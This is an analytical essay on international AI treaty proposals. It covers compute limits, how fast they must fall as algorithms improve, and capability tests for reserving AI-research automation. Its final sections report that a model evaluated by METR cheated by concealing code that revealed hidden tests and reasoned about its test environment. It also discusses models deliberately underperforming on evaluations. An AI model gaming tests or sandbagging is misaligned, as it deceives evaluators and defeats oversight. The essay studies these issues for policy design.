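Aguirre avoids this omission by applying the cap of 10^27 FLOP to "output compute", which includes all computation that could have changed an answer, whether from training the model, preparing its data or running it. A fine-tuned model's total includes the compute of the original, and a distilled model's total includes that of the model it learned from. A hobbyist who fine-tunes a model just above 10^25 FLOP would have to report it, though it would still be far below the cap.

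The count stops wherever a person has made a significant change to the input. Without this rule, an article that a journalist wrote with a chatbot's help would add the chatbot's entire training compute to the count for any model later trained on the article. Trial models that developers discard by their own judgement don't count either. Both exceptions are reasonable, but both could be abused. For example, a company could pay someone to edit the material a little at each stage and claim that the count starts again. The treaty would have to define a significant change, and I doubt a clean definition exists for text that a machine wrote and a person revised.

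The cap includes inference, but it is much too high to restrain it. A model with 100 billion active parameters that took 9 × 10^26 FLOP to train would have 10^26 FLOP left under the cap. That is enough for 5 × 10^14 tokens of reasoning for every answer, over thirty times as much text as Llama-3 was trained on. In practice, only the speed limit can restrain inference. Aguirre defines speed as the computation that goes into the next output divided by the time since the last one. For a model that runs steadily, this is roughly the computing speed of its cluster.

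Even that would allow the 1.4 million copies. The limit would matter more for systems that need a great deal of computation for each answer. If one copy of a future system needed 10^16 FLOP/s to do an expert's work, Aguirre's limit would allow at most 10,000 copies on a cluster and *A Narrow Path* at most 1,000. So the speed limit would be most useful in the first years of a new ability, while running it still takes a lot of computation, and less useful once developers had made it more efficient.

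### Spreading the work over many clusters

Ten clusters of 10^19 FLOP/s have the same combined speed as one cluster of 10^20, but whether they can do the same work depends on how much they need to communicate. In ordinary training the chips constantly exchange corrections to the model, so slow connections between sites slow the training. Some methods, such as Google's DiPaCo, exchange corrections less often. The law firm Fenwick, in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, points out that such methods might let a developer train a frontier model without triggering rules on clusters. President Biden's 2023 order had this gap because its speed threshold of 10^20 applied to a single data centre with fast internal connections.

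The limit on total operations covers much of the gap for training. A run that uses 10^27 FLOP still breaks the rule when it is spread over ten sites. To detect this, someone has to add up the operations at all the sites, so the chips' owners must report to the same authority or to authorities that share their records.

Inference is easier than training to split among clusters, and its total is harder to track. Repeated sampling needs almost no communication. A hundred clusters can each try a problem a thousand times and send back a few pages of text over an ordinary internet connection. Each could stay just below 10^19 FLOP/s while together they ran at nearly 10^21. Aguirre suggests chips that connect only to other chips on an approved list. This would obstruct training across sites, but people could still pass text between sites.

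Under Aguirre's definition, the operator has broken the limit if the hundred clusters contribute to one answer, because all their computation counts towards it. But a chip's meter records how many operations it performed, not where the results went, so an inspector would need the operator's software logs to check this. Copies that never combine their results wouldn't count together, even if one criminal group had set each to attack a different bank.

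Metering each operator's total computation would work better than limiting each cluster. Aguirre describes chips that perform only a licensed number of operations before they need new permission, which would let a regulator add up one company's use across all its sites. But a popular chatbot answering millions of separate questions may use as much computation as a huge coordinated project. A limit on the total would restrict the chatbot too, unless the regulator looked at what the company was doing, and Aguirre hopes to limit oversight to measurements that don't expose models or data. A per-cluster speed limit is therefore useful for restraining training, but it only weakly restrains inference that an operator deliberately spreads across clusters.

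### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre doesn't expect his compute limits to prevent AGI. He thinks the limits can probably stop a runaway to superintelligence, but would have to be quite low to stop an AGI powerful enough to disrupt society. For AGI he relies on a definition based on the combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence.

Aguirre counts a system as strongly autonomous if it can carry out many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without significant human oversight, or can easily be made to do so. A strongly general system has a wide range of uses, including tasks its developers didn't train it for, and a significant ability to learn new ones. A strongly intelligent system matches human experts at the tasks it does best, and a general model must do so across a broad range of tasks. By these definitions, GPT-4 is general but not autonomous or intelligent,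 AlphaFold is intelligent but not general, and a self-driving car is autonomous but not general.

What the developer must do depends on the number of strong properties. A safety case here is a documented argument that the risk of major harm is acceptably low.

| Tier | System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
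| 2 | Strong in two | Registration | Safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Government approval of a safety plan | Safety case that guarantees limits on the risk, a kill switch and other controls |
| 4 | Above 10^27 FLOP or 10^20 FLOP/s | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The definition also determines when developers are strictly liable for harm. If a system is strong in all three, its developers would owe compensation even if nobody could prove negligence, and a victim could sue any of the companies involved. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. Developers could avoid strict liability by showing that a system is weak, narrow, passive or reliably safe. Aguirre hopes that most companies would then choose not to build AGI, but any company that could provide the guarantees would still be allowed to build it below the compute limits.

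A treaty could use the third tier to define the work reserved for a consortium, but that would probably include most of the current frontier. Leading commercial models now match experts on many tasks and carry out long software projects with little supervision. By contrast, no publicly known model exceeds the limit of 10^27 FLOP. Developers couldn't easily avoid the category by selling a passive version, because a short program that lets a chat model use other software can make it autonomous. Aguirre concedes that improving one of the three properties tends to improve the others.

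The definition misses some dangerous narrow systems. A system with expert knowledge of viruses might be neither general nor autonomous, but Aguirre says it should probably go in a higher tier anyway. His liability rules also have a gap. A developer can avoid strict liability by staying below a compute threshold, which must be at least ten times lower than the main limits. If lawmakers set it at 10^26 FLOP, the developer of an AGI trained with 10^25 FLOP would avoid strict liability, however capable the system was. A much lower threshold would fix this, but only until more efficient algorithms let developers train AGI below it too.

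### Moving the limits

Aguirre describes the limits in both prohibitions as starting points. The international agency could lower them to compensate for better algorithms, or raise them if that were safe and advisable, for instance once developers could prove their systems safe. It would settle the numbers in discussion with the member states, which would then give them legal force. He doesn't require a different majority for lowering a limit than for raising it. I think lowering one should take a smaller majority, because a delay may allow a catastrophe, while a delay in raising one mostly holds up useful work.

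The cuts might have to be large. Aguirre cites a study in which the computation needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If frontier models improved at that rate, the limit would have to fall from 10^27 to 10^25 FLOP in about five years to keep outside developers at the same level of ability. After the twenty years that *A Narrow Path* is meant to last, it would be about 10^19 FLOP, which a single H100 can perform in three hours. Twenty years is too far to extrapolate one trend, but even if the exponent fell half as fast, the limit would end up near 10^23 FLOP. The plan's institutions would therefore have to keep cutting the limit or rely mainly on their bans on particular kinds of AI.

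Aguirre expects that as hardware improves, the caps will apply to ever smaller clusters and perhaps eventually to individual chips. He accepts that the amount of computation could become largely irrelevant, in which case governments would have to regulate systems by their risks or abilities instead.

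## The MIRI draft agreement: a low limit that must fall as algorithms improve

Aguirre would let an international agency lower his limits as algorithms improve, but he doesn't say how often or by how much. Researchers at MIRI have examined that problem in more detail. They think superintelligence built with current methods would plausibly lead to human extinction, and in November 2025 they published a draft agreement to prevent it.

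Scher and colleagues propose that a coalition led by the United States and China prohibit all training above 10^24 FLOP, including by its own members, until someone knows how to build superintelligence safely, which could take decades. They mention a globally monitored development project as one possible condition for lifting the ban, so a consortium would come at the end of the process, if at all.

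Even so, the MIRI draft specifies its line more fully than any of the other AI proposals. Besides setting numerical limits, it specifies how to count operations, what counts as a training run, what happens to existing models, how many chips may go unmonitored, which techniques developers may use, and who may change each of these rules. A treaty could reserve work beyond this line for a consortium by exempting the consortium from the training limit and the research restrictions.

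### The thresholds

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training below 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
| Training from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval, monitoring and approved techniques only |
| Training above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited, unless the agency grants an exception |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Operating more than 16 H100-equivalents together | Only at a declared and monitored site |

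Scher and colleagues kept the 10^22 and 10^24 thresholds in the version they presented at a 2026 conference, though they call all their numbers best guesses.

The draft defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that, so the draft presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. A company therefore couldn't defend a model that exceeded the limits by saying it was only for translation.

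Miotti's draft treaty counted operations on 32-bit numbers and so missed most modern training. Scher and colleagues count the higher of the 16-bit equivalent and the raw number of operations, so a developer gains nothing by switching number formats. Their definition of a training run covers reinforcement learning and self-play, in which a model practises against itself. The computation a model uses to produce practice answers therefore probably counts, but the computation used to produce answers bought from another model doesn't.

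Models that exist when the agreement takes effect stay legal, whatever their size. Scher and colleagues reason that a ban on using these models would fail because many of their weights are already public, but that states can still stop people from changing them substantially. Any further training of an existing model is treated as post-training, and only the new operations count toward the limit of 10^23 FLOP. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3, that allows about 240 billion tokens of further training. A hospital could train it on 24 billion tokens of medical text without asking anyone for permission.

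This is a much better rule for hobbyists than one that counts the original run's compute toward every fine-tuned model. But the limits apply to each run, and the articles don't specify whether to add up successive runs on the same model. On a literal reading, a developer could put an old model through a hundred runs of just under 10^22 FLOP each and use nearly 10^24 in total without reporting any of them. A cumulative limit per model would prevent this.

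For training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer's government must give the agency all the training code, access to all the training data and an estimate of the total computation. American and Chinese inspectors must be physically present and approve the run in writing before it starts, and either side can refuse. The agency can then ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if its abilities look worrying. At the two dollars per chip-hour assumed earlier, a run of 10^22 FLOP costs less than $6,000, so flying two foreign inspectors to a university might cost more than the project they have to approve. The agency can reduce this burden by presuming approval for safe categories of work.

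It can also allow runs above 10^24 FLOP for safety evaluations and other work that its director-general considers safe, including the narrow uses mentioned earlier, unless the United States or China objects.

### Sixteen chips

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Anyone with more computing speed than sixteen H100s in one place, or connected closely enough to work together, would have to keep the hardware at a declared site. Three ordinary eight-H100 servers in the same building would exceed the limit. The draft also caps the cluster's total memory, which makes it harder to spread a forbidden run over many small clusters.

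Scher and colleagues chose the number so that a cluster nobody watches would take too long to reach the training limit. An H100 performs at most 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Sixteen of them at 50% of that speed perform about 7.9 × 10^15, and

10^24 FLOP ÷ (7.9 × 10^15 FLOP/s) ≈ 1.26 × 10^8 seconds, or four years.

With 8-bit numbers the chips need only two years. This is the relevant figure, and the one Scher and colleagues use, because the draft counts 8-bit operations in full. The same cluster would reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP in about a week. MIRI says a two-year run would be unprecedented and that someone might notice it, but concedes that inspectors probably can't reliably monitor clusters of this size.

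### Approved techniques and restricted research

A limit on computation is of little use if developers keep finding ways to do more with the same amount. The draft would therefore require the agency to keep a list of approved techniques, and runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only those. The list would generally include methods that existed before the agreement and exclude newer ones.

This covers methods that a list of banned techniques would miss, since any unforeseen method is forbidden until the agency approves it. But harmless improvements also have to wait for approval, including ones that would make a model cheaper to run or more reliable.

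A separate article restricts research, at any scale, on better ways of training general-purpose models, methods for training across scattered sites, AI chip manufacturing, and more powerful or efficient chip designs. The agency would sort this work into controlled research, which governments must monitor, and prohibited research, which nobody may do, fund, teach or publish. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, stays unrestricted as long as it doesn't advance general abilities.

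That condition will be hard to apply. Suppose a team doing permitted research on protein models finds a better optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training. The same optimiser may well make language models cheaper to train, but the team may not find out until someone tries it. The draft lets a research division answer questions about the boundary and move it. That is probably the best a treaty can do, but researchers would have to ask often.

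The draft is also unclear about inference. Its definition of frontier methods excludes prompting and anything else that doesn't change a model's parameters, but its commentary says the ban should cover better inference algorithms too.

To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. Watching a few thousand people is feasible for two large intelligence services. Scher and colleagues admit that a handful of researchers developing an entirely different approach on ordinary computers would be much harder to find.

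### How fast a limit has to fall

Suppose better methods divide the training compute needed for a given level of ability by g every year. To keep outside developers at the same level, a limit that starts at T0 has to fall after t years to

T(t) = T0 / g^t.

Because g compounds, it soon matters more than the starting limit. Setting that limit ten times lower gains a little over two years if g is 3, but only ten months if g is 16.

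Estimates of g vary enormously. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) compared hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the pre-training compute needed for a given performance fell about threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this with a guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and an estimate of about threefold based on the falling price of using open models. The similarity of these three figures is weaker evidence than it seems, because one is a guess and another is based on prices.

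MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a gain of 16-fold to 60-fold a year. It draws a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached each level of ability with the least training compute, and it includes gains from post-training. Some of the difference comes from reasoning models, which use less compute in training and more at inference. Later developers may also have tuned their models to the tests, or trained on text that contained the answers. These are reasons to think 60 is too high, but 3 may be too low, because a treaty limit also has to cope with gains from post-training.

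Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts the annual gain at several-fold, possibly tenfold or more, and warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. It also suggests that most of the gain may come from better data. If so, a list of approved algorithms would leave much of the progress unrestricted unless inspectors also judged the training data.

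The table applies the formula to a limit of 10^24 FLOP, with g = 6 as a middle case in Epoch AI's range. The times in brackets show how long sixteen H100s, running at half their rated 8-bit speed, would take to reach the lowered limit.

| Annual gain g | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3 × 10^23 (8 months) | 3.7 × 10^22 (27 days) | 4.1 × 10^21 (3 days) |
| 6 | 1.7 × 10^23 (4 months) | 4.6 × 10^21 (3 days) | 1.3 × 10^20 (2 hours) |
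| 16 | 6.3 × 10^22 (46 days) | 2.4 × 10^20 (4 hours) | 9.5 × 10^17 (1 minute) |
| 60 | 1.7 × 10^22 (12 days) | 4.6 × 10^18 (5 minutes) | 1.3 × 10^15 (under a tenth of a second) |

The last figure is absurdly low. One H100 performs 1.3 × 10^15 operations in about a second, and nobody expects that to be enough to train a good language model by 2030. Algorithms may have improved 60-fold a year for two years, but that rate can't continue for five. A threefold annual gain is much more plausible, and even at that rate the limit falls below the draft's own monitoring threshold in a little over four years.

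Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, by itself cut the necessary compute 7.2-fold, equal to nearly two years of average progress. Even if an agency lowered its limit by a third of a percent a day, the limit would be far too high on the day someone published a successor to the transformer.

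### Whether small runs benefit as much

The formula assumes that better methods help small and large runs equally. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small models. They removed modern improvements one at a time and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same accuracy at predicting text. Most improvements saved less than a factor of two. A small modern transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM, the older design that transformers replaced. When they added other researchers' estimates for gains they hadn't tested, such as better data, the total saving was about 76-fold. Ho and colleagues' method gives a 22,000-fold saving for roughly the same period.

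Gundlach and colleagues then trained both designs at several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed 7.9 times less compute to reach one level of accuracy and 29 times less to reach a better one. They extrapolated a 352-fold advantage at about 10^22 FLOP, a typical training budget in 2023. They also counted a change in how developers split a training budget between model size and data, which matters more in large runs too. Including the improvements that help equally at every size, they reconstructed a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for 88% of this gain, measured logarithmically.

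Ho and colleagues had considered whether newer methods gain more from scale and found the effect negligible. But the later models in their data were usually also larger, which makes it hard to separate the effect of better methods from the effect of scale. Controlled experiments are better evidence. However, the largest model that Gundlach and colleagues trained had only 29 million parameters, and their result for 2023 is extrapolated over several orders of magnitude. They also left out everything since 2023, including reasoning models.

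If they are right, progress at about 10^16 FLOP was only around 20-fold in ten years, or 35% a year. That is reassuring about hobbyists, but it is weak evidence about the runs that the draft leaves unmonitored. Those runs can be just below 10^22 FLOP, which counts as large in the study by Gundlach and colleagues because it is close to the size at which they calculated the 3,360-fold gain.

The finding matters more once the limit has fallen a long way. Developers would then have to test each new method in smaller runs than the one before, and the annual gain would probably shrink. The lower right of the table therefore exaggerates the cuts needed. Gundlach and colleagues also think a cap on compute could slow algorithmic progress, because developers couldn't run the large experiments needed to find out which methods work at scale.

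On the other hand, developers have focused on large runs because they could afford them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past progress favoured large runs, but suggests that a lasting limit on compute might lead developers to find algorithms that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. A treaty would give every outside developer that incentive, so it would be unwise to count on 35% a year.

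A method that looks mediocre in a small test may be a breakthrough in a large run, so the agency's inspectors may approve an unfamiliar method that they should have kept off the list if they test it only at small scale. A consortium allowed to train above the limit could test methods at full size, but it would then have the methods that outsiders most wanted to steal.

### When ordinary hardware is enough

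For developers who obey the draft, the limit might not have to fall much. If the list of techniques froze methods and data, a run of 10^24 FLOP would produce roughly the same model ten years from now as it does today. Even if algorithms still improved by 20% a year, the limit would only have to fall to 4 × 10^23 FLOP after five years. MAGIC and *A Narrow Path* have no comparable list, so they would have to lower their limits according to the table or accept more capable models from outside the consortium.

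A developer who secretly uses forbidden methods won't obey a lower limit either, so the agency has to reduce the number of chips anyone may own without supervision. Sixteen H100s take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. For the same ability to keep taking at least two years to reach, the number of chips has to fall by the same factor g. At threefold a year, the allowance falls to five chips after one year and one chip after two and a half. At sixteenfold, it falls to one chip after one year.

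By then the rule would cover hardware that ordinary firms own. A design studio, a hospital or a university department may have an eight-chip server, and a few high-end gaming cards can approach the speed of one H100. Governments would have to register millions of machines whose owners have no interest in frontier AI. Scher and colleagues say that it is unclear whether monitoring consumer computers is possible, and that it would be morally undesirable even if it worked.

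Detection becomes unreliable sooner. Scher and colleagues consider a site with 10,000 chips relatively easy to find, are unsure about 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. Their limit of 16 is already well below that, and they chose it partly because smaller sites would be even harder to find. They would consider lowering it to eight, the limit that the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treats as clearly safe. At g = 3, halving the limit offsets less than eight months of algorithmic progress.

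This is why the draft restricts research, although Scher and colleagues say such restrictions are normally a bad idea. Without them, a compute limit would last perhaps a few years before it had to be enforced in offices and homes. A consortium that reserved only large training runs and left research open would have the same problem.

### Who may change the limit

The coalition has a technical agency, led by a director-general, and an executive council above it. The council's first members are the United States and China. The agency proposes changes to the training limits, the size of unmonitored clusters and the boundary of restricted research. If waiting would be a security risk, the director-general can make a change immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. Each council member has a veto.

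To decide what to propose, the agency can test models that developers have trained within the limits and measure how much ability a given amount of compute now produces. These tests would reveal unexpected gains from data or engineering, but they would reveal little about secret methods, because the tested models may use only approved techniques.

Scher and colleagues see the need for agreement as protection against pressure to relax the rules, since neither power could raise the limit alone. But neither could lower it alone for more than thirty days. If they disagree, the limit stays the same, which allows more capable models every year as long as methods keep improving. Requiring agreement to change the limit in either direction therefore favours weaker restrictions. An automatic annual cut that both powers had to agree to suspend would correct this, and its size could be based on the tests.

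*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version on the book's website, has a different procedure. Its fifteen-member council includes the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. If the council can't reach consensus on an emergency change within 24 hours, a majority of those voting decides. Six votes could be enough if only the required minimum of ten members attend. This would make it much easier to lower the limit in time, but also to raise it. It is also hard to imagine the United States or China letting six other governments decide how much AI either may build.

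### The objection that the limit is too low

MIRI doesn't think today's frontier models are dangerous in the sense that matters to the agreement. The largest known run, Grok 4's, used 500 times the proposed limit and caused no catastrophe. Sixteen H100s would need about a thousand years to repeat that run. A critic can reasonably ask why a university should need permission for a run five orders of magnitude smaller than Grok 4's, or why a firm shouldn't own 64 chips without supervision.

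MIRI replies that nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take. Developers can predict fairly well how a larger run will improve a model's accuracy at guessing the next word, but they can't infer from this when the model will be able to do AI research by itself. The predictions also assume fixed algorithms and data. Some companies already say they can't rule out that their models would substantially help a novice make biological or chemical weapons. MIRI compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible thing is to brake hard.

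Scher and colleagues add that once a dangerous model existed, governments would have to control the use of chips to run models as well as to train them, which would require far more intrusive inspection. In August 2025 they judged that running existing models couldn't yet substantially advance the creation of superintelligence. Anyone adopting the draft would have to check whether that is still true, because the plan to monitor training and leave inference mostly alone depends on it.

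The comparison with fog justifies stopping, but stopping at the frontier would mean a limit near 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The argument for a limit 500 times lower, at 10^24 FLOP, depends on algorithmic progress. MIRI expected the agreement to take effect one or two years after the proposal, and by then a run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a better model than it did in 2025. If g is 3, it would be more than five and a half years before a run of that size could match Grok 4's 2025 run. If g is 16, it would be a little over two years, and if g is 60, about eighteen months.

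So the dispute is mostly about g. If g is 3, the critics are right that a limit of 10^25 FLOP would leave an ample margin when the agreement began, and the research restrictions could preserve that margin from then on. If g is 16, a training run of 10^25 FLOP could match Grok 4's run after seventeen months, possibly before the agreement took effect. The low limit is also less restrictive than it seems, because people could go on using every existing model and only new ones would have to be small.

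Starting at 10^24 is defensible given how much the estimates disagree. The coalition can raise a limit that turns out to be too low, but it can't recall a dangerous model's weights once people have copied them. However, the United States and China would both have to agree to raise the limit, and a government that was behind in AI would have good reason to refuse.

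## Intelsat for AGI: a compute limit joined to a test of what the model can do

Scher and colleagues presume that anyone who trains above their limit is trying to build superintelligence, because nobody could safely test a model for it. Forethought, a research organisation that studies how societies might handle very advanced AI, would test for a less extreme ability and use the result to determine what outside developers may build. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a plain-English draft treaty for a US-led project. The author calls the note work in progress and expects many details to be wrong, but the draft is concrete enough to show what a capability threshold would involve.

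The project takes its name from Intelsat, the international organisation that set up the first global satellite communications network. The project's founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries and large companies could buy shares. AI companies would build the models under contract, in training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen.

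### What the draft reserves

Member countries would agree to train a model above 10^27 FLOP only if the project approves the run. They would also have to accept oversight to verify that they aren't giving the model "the capability to meaningfully automate AI R&D" (research and development), which the draft reserves for the project. *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre would prohibit training above the same threshold. Under this draft, developers could exceed it with the project's permission, so an outside company could lawfully train a drug-design model with 10^28 FLOP.

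| Training compute | Can't meaningfully automate AI research | Can meaningfully automate AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^27 FLOP | Open | Open |
| Above 10^27 FLOP | Allowed with approval and oversight | Reserved for the project |

The gap is at the top right. A company could build an automated AI researcher with 8 × 10^26 FLOP, more than any publicly known training run has used, without breaking any rule.

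The note isn't consistent about this line. In the summary, members ban all frontier training outside the project, which would reserve the drug-design model for the project too. In the table of proposals, members stop training frontier models for AI research. The treaty text is more permissive than the summary and is the only version that gives a number. Countries outside the project would keep a share of its profits and access to AI trade as long as they had verifiably not tried to train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP without permission.

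The project could change the compute limit as it learned more about AI's abilities and as algorithms improved. Most decisions need a simple majority, and the United States would hold 52% of the votes. Major decisions need two-thirds, but the draft doesn't list changing the limit as one of them, so the United States could change it alone. It could probably also act alone to approve an individual run or settle what "meaningfully" means in a doubtful case. This follows from the plan's core idea, which Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes as giving other countries influence over a small number of decisions and leaving daily business to the United States.

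But changing what a monopoly covers is hardly a routine decision. Deleting the condition on AI research would amend the treaty and so need two-thirds of the votes. Raising the compute limit to 10^29 would have almost the same effect but need only 52%.

Even the two-thirds rule may not restrain the United States. Companies could buy up to 23% of the shares, all non-voting. If they bought the full 23% and only voting shares counted, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5% of the vote, which is more than two-thirds. The note's summary also requires two-thirds of the founding members to agree to major decisions, but the treaty text omits this requirement. Restoring it, and applying it to the compute limit, would fix both problems.

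The draft separately defines AGI as a system or collection of systems that can do essentially all economically useful tasks people can do, and more cheaply than the relevant people at any level of expertise. An expert committee decides, "if necessary", when a system meets this definition. Permanent arrangements must replace the treaty within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. The committee's finding starts the five-year period but doesn't change what outside developers may train.

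This definition would be a poor way to decide which AI work to reserve for the consortium. Unlike Aguirre's, it includes a cost condition, so a system could start to count as AGI because electricity got cheaper. Read literally, it also covers plumbing and nursing, so a system might automate AI research years before it counted as AGI.

### Why AI research

Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* gives the reasons for reserving this ability. Once AI can do all AI research, progress could become extremely fast, which might leave people little time between systems that are easy to control and systems that aren't. A developer could also turn a small lead into a decisive one. The note would give the project a monopoly on training above a compute threshold that aims at AI that can meaningfully automate machine-learning research or chip design, or produce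 technologies such as engineered pathogens. The draft treaty's condition covers only AI research, so the project could refuse to approve a large model trained on dangerous viruses but wouldn't have to.

A capability threshold can separate cases that a compute limit can't, such as the large weather model and the smaller hacking model in the earlier example. Outside developers could keep building AI of any size for cancer screening, forecasting or policy advice. Forethought expects this to make the project more acceptable to companies and to give other countries less reason to race.

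Capability thresholds also remain effective as efficiency improves. A compute limit has to keep falling to hold outsiders at the same level of capability, but a ban on the ability itself doesn't have to change. The draft keeps only part of this advantage because its ban doesn't cover models below 10^27 FLOP, even if they have the ability.

Participants in a discussion summarised by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) also wanted policy to focus on abilities such as automating large parts of research and development. They thought definitions based on existing benchmarks were poorly suited to judging strategic risk. This supports choosing AI research as the ability to watch, but it also raises doubts about the tests examiners would have to use.

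The case depends on how much automated research would speed up AI development. In a footnote to the newsletter edition, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the author reports being more hesitant about the whole project than before, partly because software alone now seems more likely to speed up progress only modestly. If so, an outside model that can do AI research is much less dangerous, and capabilities involving pathogens or hacking may be better candidates for the reserved category.

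### Choosing the ability and the test

The word "meaningfully" leaves a great deal open. Suppose an AI takes over a share f of the research work and does it s times as fast as people, while people do the rest at their old speed. Research as a whole then goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

If the AI does its share almost instantly, automating half the work doubles the speed of research, automating 90% makes it ten times as fast, and automating 99% makes it a hundred times as fast. The formula leaves out the time researchers spend waiting for chips to run their experiments, so the real gains would probably be smaller. If a treaty left "meaningfully" undefined, the word could refer to anything from a doubling of research speed to a far larger increase.

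The drafters could define the line as a speed-up in research, for example a doubling. Measuring that would mean spending months comparing research teams that use the model with teams that don't. The share of tasks the model can do is easier to test but a worse guide to danger, because going from 90% to 99% matters far more than going from 50% to 59%.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, concluded in June 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable "fully automated AI R&D" (METR 2026). Forethought's draft sets a much lower threshold, so an examiner applying it to a model like Sol would still have to decide whether partial automation was meaningful.

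After choosing the ability, the treaty body has to choose a test for it, and even good tests stop being useful. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The company worried that the model might have seen the material before, so it built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. A treaty inspector would also have to worry about whether a model had seen the test material, and a test on which one model scores 100% cannot show whether later models are better. The treaty should therefore name the ability and let the body choose, replace and keep secret the tests, although whoever chooses them could then move the line without amending the treaty.

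### Bringing out a model's best performance

A model's performance depends heavily on the software around it, called a harness. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a player must work out without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, reports results for two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for the model, which preserve its hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations.

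| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

If a treaty reserved models that score above 80%, the same Astra weights would be open to outside developers if tested in one harness and reserved if tested in the other. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare developers on equal terms, which is sensible for a ranking. A legal limit should use the harness that produces the highest score, since anyone who wants the ability will use that one.

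Provider Adapter scores can't be meaningfully compared with Standard scores. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely reported comparison did this, setting Astra's Provider Adapter score of 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's Standard score of 7.8%. TNW had also published that comparison.

A score of 99.9% doesn't settle whether Astra is AGI. ARC Prize says it isn't claiming that Astra is, because unlike the real world, the games have fixed rules and goals. Under Forethought's definition, cost would also count against Astra. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, enough to pay human testers for more than a thousand completed games at the rates ARC Prize paid.

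Developers currently want high scores, but they would want low ones if a high score meant losing the right to sell a model. They could supply a clumsy harness or train the model to do badly on the relevant tasks, so examiners would need to build their own tools and fine-tune the model themselves. When METR tested Sol, it had access to a "railfree" version as well as the final one, and to the reasoning the model writes before it answers. METR found that Sol reasoned about the test environment, so examiners also have to consider that a model may recognise a test and deliberately do worse.

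Even good examiners can only establish the minimum a model can do. Somebody may publish a better harness a year later, and a lawful model would then be over the line even though its weights hadn't changed. Certificates could expire after a year, but that doesn't help once a developer has released the weights to the public. An open-weight release should therefore require a test result well below the line.

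### Setting the pass mark

METR usually measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. Its estimate for Sol depended on how METR treated attempts in which the model cheated, for example by concealing code in its submissions that revealed the hidden tests. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness.

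| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

If the pass mark were 40 hours, a working week, Sol would be open under METR's standard method and reserved under the other two. A cautious treaty might require the top of the interval to be below the mark. Under that rule, if examiners discarded the attempts, Sol would pass only if the mark were above 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

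None of the three treatments is clearly right. Extracting a hidden answer shows hacking skill, which matters for a hacking threshold, but it doesn't show that the model could do a week of research. Counting it as failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the task without cheating, and discarding it removed all the data on several of the most informative long tasks. Drafters should choose the treatment before testing, because afterwards every government will know which one favours its own companies. METR considers none of the figures robust, and it based its conclusion about automated research on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the general trend in AI.

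A threshold can also describe the ability in words. Under OpenAI's rules for its own models, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws and build working attacks on many well-defended real systems without human help, though someone still has to decide how many systems count as "many". It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

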